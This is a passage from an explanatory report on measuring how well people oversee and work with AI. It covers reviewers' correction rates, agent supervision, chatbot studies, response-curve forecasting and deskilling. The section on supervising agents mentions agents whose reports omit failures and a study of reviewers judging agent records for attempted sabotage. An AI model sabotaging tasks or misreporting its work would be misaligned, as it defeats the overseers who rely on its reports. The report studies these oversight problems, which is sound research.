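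The researchers attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, since an answer from a usually reliable source becomes more credible if an honest search finds nothing against it. All the participants saw the AI's answer before they began their research, so the experiment can't show whether they would have searched better without it. Jain and colleagues' raters, who saw evidence but no verdict, kept their ability to correct errors, but they did a different task with a different AI.

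### Grades from a colleague or a machine

Overseers who know the subject may still make these mistakes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on grading, which they do every week. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, and gave the grade they thought was right. The work came with a list that marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily see that the proposed grade was wrong.

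The researchers randomly varied how many parts were correct and whether the teachers were told that the proposed grade of 5 came from a colleague or an AI grading system. The 5 was too harsh when four parts were correct, since the fair grade was then 8, and too lenient when one part was correct, since the fair grade was then 2.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points when they thought an AI had. These averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14 percent of the colleague average. The researchers' regression analysis estimated a larger difference of 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the proposed grade was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

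Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were least likely to challenge the AI's harsh grade. One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings of the AI partly support this, since those who thought it more capable tended to leave its harsh grade closer to 5.

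The experiment measured how far teachers' final grades were from the fair grade, not how often they corrected the error. A teacher who raised the 5 to a 7, for example, corrected most of the error but not all. Because every proposed grade was wrong, the experiment could not measure false alarms. The label had a smaller effect than the task itself. Teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake still left nearly half of the three-point error in place, even though they had the information they needed to correct it. An employer who replaced the AI with a human grader would therefore still have a serious problem with checking.

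### Supervising an agent's actions

In all these experiments, the reviewer judged a finished answer. An AI agent instead carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and some of these can't be undone. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that current agents are built in ways that make them hard to supervise. It makes proposals but reports no new experiment.

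Accuracy is almost useless as a score when an agent takes many actions and few are harmful. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of them harmful, and a person has to approve each. Someone who approves everything is right 99.5 percent of the time. A more careful reviewer who catches the harmful action half the time, but wrongly objects to 2 percent of the harmless ones, stops the agent needlessly about four times per run, and only about one in nine of their objections is justified. The reviewer mostly learns that objecting wastes time, which may contribute to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, where people go on clicking "approve" without paying attention.

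Judging each action separately can also miss the error. An agent's job may include reading a confidential file and sending email, but not emailing the file's contents to a stranger. To notice this, the reviewer has to remember what the agent has done, is trying to do and is allowed to do. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, and people tend to lose it when they watch a process instead of taking part. Agents also produce plans, messages and tool results faster than anyone can read them. The supervisor is often the user, who wants the job finished as well as checked.

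Reviewers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code which passed its tests was correct. Both assumptions can be wrong, and an agent's report may leave out its failures. Checking the report against a log of the agent's actions is safer, but even a full record can be hard to judge. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided committees reviewed 105 records of agents' work and were right only 61 percent of the time about whether the agent had behaved suspiciously. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, because at least one label seemed to record whether sabotage had succeeded rather than whether the agent had attempted it.

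For agents, the correction rate needs a time limit, because a reviewer who objects after the agent has deleted files has noticed the error without preventing it. Evaluators should count the harmful actions that the reviewer stops in time and count needless interruptions separately. When the harm comes from a combination of steps, they should score the whole run.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of the agent's errors from which to calculate the share a reviewer catches. A reviewer who approves 99 percent of actions may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for signs of the latter, such as approvals getting faster as the work gets more complex. They also propose planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches.

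Planted errors come closest to measuring the correction rate on the job, but the estimate may be rough. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 percent. The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones, and reviewers who expect a test may look harder than usual. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure may stop reflecting good oversight once an employer makes it a target.

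## Whether tests of the parts predict the whole

Testing a human and an AI together is slow and expensive. An evaluator has to recruit and pay people, find cases with known answers, and may have to start again when the vendor updates the AI. An AI can take a test alone overnight. Evaluators would therefore save a lot of work if they could test the human and the AI separately and calculate from the results how well the two will do together.

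Someone who relies on component tests could be making any of three claims:

- The scores claim: the human's accuracy alone and the AI's accuracy alone fix the team's accuracy.
- The overlap claim: the two accuracies fix it once the evaluator also knows how often both members are wrong on the same case.
- The response claim: the two accuracies fix it once the evaluator also knows how people's answers change when they see the AI's output.

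### One pair of scores, many results

The next table uses the same separate scores as the invented example, 800 correct outputs for the AI and 700 for the human, but varies how many errors the two share and what the reviewer does when they disagree. The original reviewer adopts the AI's answer in 75 percent of the cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 30 percent of the cases where only the reviewer is right. For a more careful reviewer, these rates are 90 and 80 percent.

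| Correct outputs for a reviewer who | No shared errors | 100 shared errors | 200 shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores the AI | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Behaves like the original reviewer | 785 | 780 | 775 |
| Always follows the AI | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Is more careful | 930 | 860 | 790 |
| Always knows which answer is right | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

The scores claim is false, because the same two scores are compatible with anything from 700 to 1,000 correct outputs. The overlap claim is also false, because results still range from 700 to 900 when there are 100 shared errors in every case. An evaluator who knows the overlap can tell how much a good reviewer could gain, but not whether this reviewer is good. The original reviewer can hardly tell good advice from bad, so removing 100 shared errors would gain them only 5 correct outputs.

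The overlap claim holds up better when the person never sees the AI's answer and a fixed rule chooses between their answers. An evaluator can then record both sets of answers and replay any rule on them, as Shi and colleagues did with their routers. The evaluator needs a record of each case as well as the total number of shared errors, because the rule has to pick the right member each time. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a router must be able to identify where each member is better. It can't fully do this when the person relies on information the system can't observe, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient. A replay also assumes people will answer as they did in the test, although they may work differently once they know they receive only the hard cases.

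The response claim is harder to assess. The team's score in the table follows from simple arithmetic:

- correct outputs = both right + (adoption rate × only the AI right) + (keeping rate × only the human right)

For the original reviewer, this gives 600 + 0.75 × 200 + 0.30 × 100 = 780. But an evaluator who measured those two rates by watching the reviewer work with the AI has already run the joint test, so the formula reproduces its result. The response claim is useful only if a response measured once still holds after the AI, the screen or the selection of cases changes.

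### An alarm and the person who checks it

Engineers met this problem earlier with alarms in power stations and cockpits. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and the person who checks it as two imperfect detectors whose information partly overlaps. Designers usually set the threshold at which the alarm sounds to give the best balance between faults detected and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods calculated that this threshold does not give the best results for the alarm and the person together. The best threshold for the pair depends on how the person monitors and how busy they are.

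Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 10,000 instrument readings indicate a fault. An operator with enough time confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones. A busy operator matches those rates when there are 80 alarms, but confirms only half of the real ones when there are 290 alarms.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real faults that set off the alarm | 60 | 90 |
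| False alarms | 20 | 200 |
| Errors by the alarm alone | 60 | 210 |
| Errors with an operator who has time | 47 | 29 |
| Errors with a busy operator | 47 | 65 |

The high threshold does much better when the alarm is tested alone. When the operator has time, the low threshold is better, because the operator can dismiss false alarms but won't learn of a fault that sets off no alarm. The high threshold is better again when the operator is busy. To choose correctly, a designer would have to know the operator's workload, which no test of the alarm would reveal.

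Later experiments with people supported the view that overlap and response both matter. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) gave a person and an alarm information that was independent, partly shared or wholly shared. The more information they shared, the worse the pair became at telling normal states from abnormal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the pair shared much of their information, a condition Elvers and Elrif thought more typical of real work.

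*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared people's use of an automated aid with mathematical models of combining two opinions, which ranged from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. The aid would be right about 93 percent of the time if signals were present in half the trials, and it told participants how certain it was. The teams still performed almost as badly as the least efficient models predicted, and they combined their information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. An evaluator who knew how good the aid was and assumed that people would use it sensibly would have greatly overestimated the teams' performance.

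### Medical advice from a chatbot

The output of an alarm or an AI judge doesn't depend on what the person thinks of it. In a conversation, the AI's output depends partly on what the person types, so a test of the AI alone may give it a different problem from the one it faces when working with a person.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed how large the difference can be. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which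 searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average and chose the best course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group, which worked without the models, chose the course of action about as well as the people using them, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

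The conversations show where the information was lost:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model answers alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

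The fall from the first row to the second came partly from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

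The larger fall came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. Some of this fall may reflect the scoring, because a response counted as a success if it contained any relevant condition, which favors longer lists. List length does not affect the scores for choosing a course of action, and people did worse than the models there too, although the gap was smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically clear.

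The researchers also checked whether a developer could have foreseen these failures from standard tests, using 236 questions on the same conditions from a medical licensing benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the scenario itself. The study took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking patients for missing details. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will help real users. A model that interviewed people well would recover some of the accuracy lost to missing details, but people would still have to choose between its suggestions.

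### Exam questions turned into conversations

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested the claim about scores more directly, using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard AI benchmark. For each question, they measured how often people answered correctly alone, how often GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b each did so alone, and how often people did so after chatting with one of the models. The main study recruited 650 online workers.

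A formula that combined the two separate accuracies predicted the joint accuracy on each question with a correlation of 0.63 (1 would be perfect) when people went straight to the AI, and 0.55 when they first tried the question themselves. The separate scores thus accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in joint accuracy between questions. Random error lowers these figures somewhat because few people answered each question, but it can't explain most of the shortfall. The AI's accuracy alone had a correlation of about 0.45 with the joint accuracy, and Chang and colleagues calculated that this correlation would have been at least 0.88 if only random error had lowered it.

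Component tests also exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-4o alone beat Llama by 25 percentage points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by 9 points when they went straight to the AI and by 5 when they tried answering on their own first. The joint results, unlike the separate ones, might reasonably lead a company that wanted to save money to choose the smaller model.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. Only 34 percent of these conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the person more or less copying out the question, receiving an answer and submitting it. Across all the conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in just 36 percent, a wrong answer in 21 percent and no clear answer in the rest, often after the person asked a related question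 or left out something important. Some people's prompts also led a model to the right answer on questions it nearly always got wrong alone.

These results count against the overlap claim as well as the scores claim. The AI's errors changed with the person's prompts, so the researchers could not have predicted which errors the person and the AI would share in conversation by counting the errors the two shared when working separately.

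### Simulated people

Developers have tried to avoid the cost of joint tests by having one language model play the user and another the assistant. If the simulated user behaved as real users do, developers could learn how people would respond to the assistant without recruiting any.

In the medical study, simulated patients did not predict how real people would perform. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Simulated patients and real people were also good at naming conditions in different scenarios.

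Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar problem in customer service. They had 451 people carry out 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, with an AI agent that had also been tested with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people objected. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

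The result can also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that the same agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet playing the user.

Better simulators may still be useful for comparing assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulators in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Those given a profile of each user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on their real conversations, which raised its correlation with people's accuracy on new questions from about 0.4 to about 0.64. This was only slightly better than testing Llama alone, which gave a correlation of 0.61 on the same questions.

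Reliance seems especially hard to simulate. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with published figures on how often people accept an AI's answer instead of looking it up. The figures covered five subject areas and three levels of expressed confidence. The best simulator was wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. The study used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better, but a developer would need human data to find out.

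### Nurses and misleading predictions

David Woods, who helped to develop the idea of joint cognitive systems, has since worked with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo at Ohio State University on a method called Joint Activity Testing. An evaluator using it:

1. chooses realistic cases on which the AI ranges from very accurate to badly misleading
2. has people work through the cases with and without the AI
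3. measures how people's performance changes as the AI gets better or worse
4. examines the good, mediocre and misleading cases separately instead of averaging them

In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten cases using the researchers' patient-monitoring software. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave higher ratings to the patients who were heading for an emergency. Sometimes they had no AI help, and otherwise they saw the AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

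In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods report that participants performed 53 to 67 percent better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without help. A decline of 100 percent would mean that they no longer distinguished them at all, and a larger decline would mean that they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

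Tested separately, the nurses and the AI would have looked like a promising team. The nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the AI struggled with, which suggests that each could cover for the other. But when the AI gave a misleading prediction on those cases, the nurses consistently misjudged them. The AI's notes on the data hardly helped, even when they did not support its prediction. Rayo said that the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away".

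The study deliberately included misleading predictions, so it doesn't show how the nurses would do on an ordinary ward, which depends on how often the AI misleads them there. If we take the middle of each range and ignore the cases in between, the AI would have to be very accurate about 1.8 times as often as it was badly misleading for the nurses' gains to offset their losses on average.

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that joint testing is currently the only reliable way to predict how people and AI will perform together. But their results don't rule out a method that needs less joint testing. If nurses respond consistently to good and bad predictions, a hospital could measure those responses once, then calculate how well nurses would perform with a new AI from how often it makes each kind of prediction.

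### Forecasting a team from a response curve

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed and tested such a method for fact-checking. Their AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave each statement a probability x of being true. They first adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements with x = 0.7 were true.

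They then defined V(x) as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the probability x. If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below 0.5, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. A designer can compare the two chances to decide which cases to give to people. At x = 0.5, people should decide, because they were right 62 percent of the time and the AI is right only half the time. The AI should decide at x = 0.81, where it is right 81 percent of the time and people were right about 79 percent.

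The same two values are enough to forecast a team. Suppose the AI gives 400 statements a probability of 0.5 and another 600 a probability of 0.81:

- people decide everything and see the AI's probability: 400 × 0.62 + 600 × 0.79 = 722 correct
- the AI decides everything: 400 × 0.50 + 600 × 0.81 = 686 correct
- people decide the uncertain cases and the AI the rest: 400 × 0.62 + 600 × 0.81 = 734 correct

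If a better AI left only 100 statements at 0.5, the designer could repeat the calculation with the new numbers without running another experiment.

This works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and on nothing else about the AI, such as how it words the message or how it arrived at the probability. For example, a message of "70 percent" must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI put every statement in the group at 70 percent, or half at 50 percent and half at 90. If this assumption holds, the designer doesn't have to know why people respond as they do, because V(x) already includes effects such as people being overconfident or making less effort when the AI seems sure.

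The assumption can fail when the person and the AI share evidence. If a person has exactly the same information as the AI, and the AI is at 50 percent on every statement, the person is guessing too and is right half the time. If the AI is instead certain about every statement, half of them true and half false, the person knows every answer and is always right. A designer who reports only the AI's average would show the person 50 percent in both cases, even though the person's accuracy differs. A designer can therefore leave out a separate measure of overlap between the person's information and the AI's only when that overlap is small. It was small in this experiment, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.20 between people's assessments and the AI's after accounting for the true answer.

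In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia and saw the AI's probability for each one. The researchers used these judgements to estimate V(x) and to forecast the accuracy of five designs. In September they tested all five with 2,000 other people. When the AI's probability was hidden, people knew only what share of the statements were true.

| Design | Forecast | Result |
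|---|---:|---:|
| AI decides the confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

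Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, but a small error was easier to achieve in some designs than in others. In the first two, the AI decided more than half of the cases, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those in the same way for the forecast and the result, so only the cases people decided could add to the error. The third design repeated the July experiment with new participants and still came out 1.2 points lower, so the forecasts could hardly have been much more accurate. When the researchers forecast the other designs from the September data instead, the largest error was 2.0 points.

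The design with three levels, in which people saw a probability of 24, 57 or 81 percent, was a more demanding test. V(x) predicted that people would be right 73 percent of the time at the lowest level and 79 percent at the highest, and the actual figures were 73 and 78 percent. A forecast based on how well people judged the same kinds of statements without the AI would have been 61 and 74 percent. People's measured response to the AI therefore predicted their accuracy with its help well, while their unaided accuracy was a poor predictor.

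The forecast was least accurate for people working without the AI's probability, who did better than expected. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky think this is because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. This is a mild form of the overlap their assumption rules out.

Dividing the cases between the AI and people mattered more than helping people decide them. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI was uncertain about those cases, so its probability gave people little information. When people made every decision, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone, which was right 73.3 percent of the time.

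The researchers also used V(x) to estimate how accurate teams would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, using web search. Sol alone was right on 86.4 percent of the statements. The best design would assign 13.9 percent of the statements to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7 percent. If people saw Sol's probabilities and made every decision themselves, their forecast accuracy would be 83.0 percent, lower than Sol's alone.

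Nobody has tested that projection with people. It assumes they would treat a probability from Sol exactly as they treated one from GPT-4o in 2024. The participants could search the web while GPT-4o could not, and a model that searches the same pages might share more of their errors. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol's real error rate would be nearer 5 percent than 14, and people would have even less to add.

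### Single verdicts and open conversations

The response claim still holds for tasks like this one, in which a person gives a single verdict and the AI's output amounts to a probability. However, the researchers learned V(x) from 45,030 judgements by people who were looking at the AI's output, so their forecasts for other designs relied on a joint test of one design. The method reduces the number of joint tests needed, but an evaluator who has only component tests can't use it.

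A response curve is also specific to the people and the display it was measured with. The fact-checkers made mistakes mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Correcting that would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues instead gave the AI too little weight, so a hospital could not use the fact-checkers' curve. The nurses' red bar suggests that the display matters too. The fact-checking experiment could not test this because it always showed the AI's output as a plain probability. The curve may also shift as long use of the AI changes people's skills.

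Evaluating oversight requires one more measurement, because V(x) combines corrections and false alarms in a single number. At x = 0.81, for example, people who are right 79 percent of the time might be correcting about a third of the AI's errors or three quarters of them, depending on how many of its right answers they reject. To forecast the correction rate, an evaluator should estimate a separate curve for it from the same judgements, then check the forecast on a new design. The fact-checking experiment tested only forecasts of accuracy.

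No comparable method has worked for open conversations. V(x) takes the AI's output as given, but the patients in Bean and colleagues' study influenced the output by what they typed and then chose what to take from it. A response curve for a conversation would have to cover every message a person might send and every reply. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky leave multi-round exchanges to future research. Supervising an agent raises a similar problem, because each approval or objection changes what the agent does next.

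When an AI gives single verdicts, an evaluator can therefore run one joint test in which the AI's confidence varies widely, use the results to forecast how alternative designs would perform, and test the most promising ones. For chatbots and agents, the evaluator should repeat the joint test after any major change to the model or the interface. Component tests can still rule out some options beforehand. If a medical chatbot gives poor advice even when given the whole scenario, there is little reason to recruit 1,298 people to test how well it advises users who describe only part of it.

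## How working with AI changes human skill

A person's unaided score measures their ability at the time of the test. After months of working with an AI, they may be better or worse at doing the job without it. An employer who still uses the old score will then misjudge how much the person contributes, and may discover during an outage that nobody can still do the work without the AI.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse while a machine does the work. Other changes can be mistaken for it. Beginners may never acquire the skill, because the AI did the work they would have learned from. Experienced people may keep the skill but try less hard when an AI is usually there to help. Or they may specialise, letting one skill fade while they build another that the job now needs more. A programmer who forgets the exact wording of commands but gets better at finding faults has probably made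 a good trade.

| Change | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|
| Deskilling | Unaided performance before people start using AI and again after long use, compared with similar people who worked without it throughout |
| Never acquiring the skill | Unaided performance before and after training, with beginners assigned at random to train with or without AI |
| Less effort | Unaided performance before AI arrives, while people still use it for other cases and after it has gone, with signs of effort such as time spent, compared with people who never had it |
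| Sensible specialisation | Unaided performance on both the old tasks and the new ones, before and after, compared with people who kept the old job |

The comparison group matters because performance also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a heavier workload or harder cases.

### The operator in reserve

The best-known argument that automation causes deskilling is about factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

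An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new operating level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may now control it no better than a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

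Someone who still has the skill may not know enough about the current situation to use it. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have time to do this.

Something similar happens in programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about their own code. This shows that they knew less about their own work, but it doesn't show that they had become worse programmers, because both groups had some AI help and the questions were about only one program.

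Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would have no chance to learn the skills that automated plants depended on, since the plants of her day were run by former manual operators. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or practice on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. At one automated plant she knew of, the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

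Her paper draws on earlier studies and doesn't measure how fast skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

### A few minutes of help

Even a short period of AI help can be followed by worse unaided work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution in its prompt, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem and received the same pay regardless, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

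The second experiment repeated this with more people and a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for an American college admission test. Each session lasted about 15 minutes or less.

| Final three problems, without AI | Fractions, first | Fractions, second | Reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
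| Solved, after AI help | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after AI help | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with the AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak performers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

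How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people who had the AI said they used it mainly to get answers. This group later solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had scored similarly before the AI appeared. But people chose how to use it, and those who wanted only answers may have cared less about the task.

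All the tests came immediately after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Lost skill may also explain only part of it. The people without AI had just practised on their own, so some of the gap may come from practice that the AI users missed. The skipping suggests that the AI users also made less effort. Liu and colleagues propose that people who get used to instant answers find unaided work slower and more tiring.

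A later experiment on fractions did not clearly reproduce the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) analysed 704 people in Britain. Some of them practised with an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request, and they knew in advance that they would take a test without it. They answered 62 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for people who had practised without AI. Their odds of a right answer were 0.80 times as high, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.42 to 1.51, so the result is compatible with no harm and also with harm as large as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

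Fewer than 40 percent of the people with this assistant ever asked it for a full answer. Among everyone with AI access, those who asked for full answers more often did worse on the test, though they were also less confident to begin with. Maier and colleagues showed some participants a short message after each problem, describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. They asked for fewer full answers and did somewhat better on the test, roughly matching those who had never had AI. Awarding more points for using less help had no clear effect on requests for full answers or test scores.

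### Learning a new skill with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used a Python library called Trio and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for explanations or finished code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

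The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those who didn't, and they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to review an AI's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn.

Four programmers who let the AI write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so these averages are only suggestive. Because all of them were new to Trio, the experiment shows a failure to learn but can't show the loss of an existing skill. The researchers also didn't test whether the programmers who used AI would catch up after more practice.

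The same problem appears in schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better during practice than those without GPT-4, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. The trial also included an AI tutor designed to guide students, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the tutor largely avoided this harm.

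AI can plausibly improve human skill, not just avoid harming it. Maier and colleagues cite research in which AI tutors built on good teaching practice outperformed active classroom teaching, and other work in which AI-written mathematics hints taught students about as much as hints from human tutors. An AI tutor that is always available could also give people more practice than they would otherwise get. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that using AI in initial training improved trainees' later independent examinations, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

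The obvious explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that skill was more closely related to how much people kept reasoning independently than to how often they asked for help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that this explanation fits the evidence, but found no study that randomly varied how the thinking was divided between person and AI. Without such a study, we can't rule out that better learners simply choose to think for themselves.

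### Endoscopists before and after AI

Researchers have to follow experienced people at work to find out whether they lose their skills. The most discussed study of this kind concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

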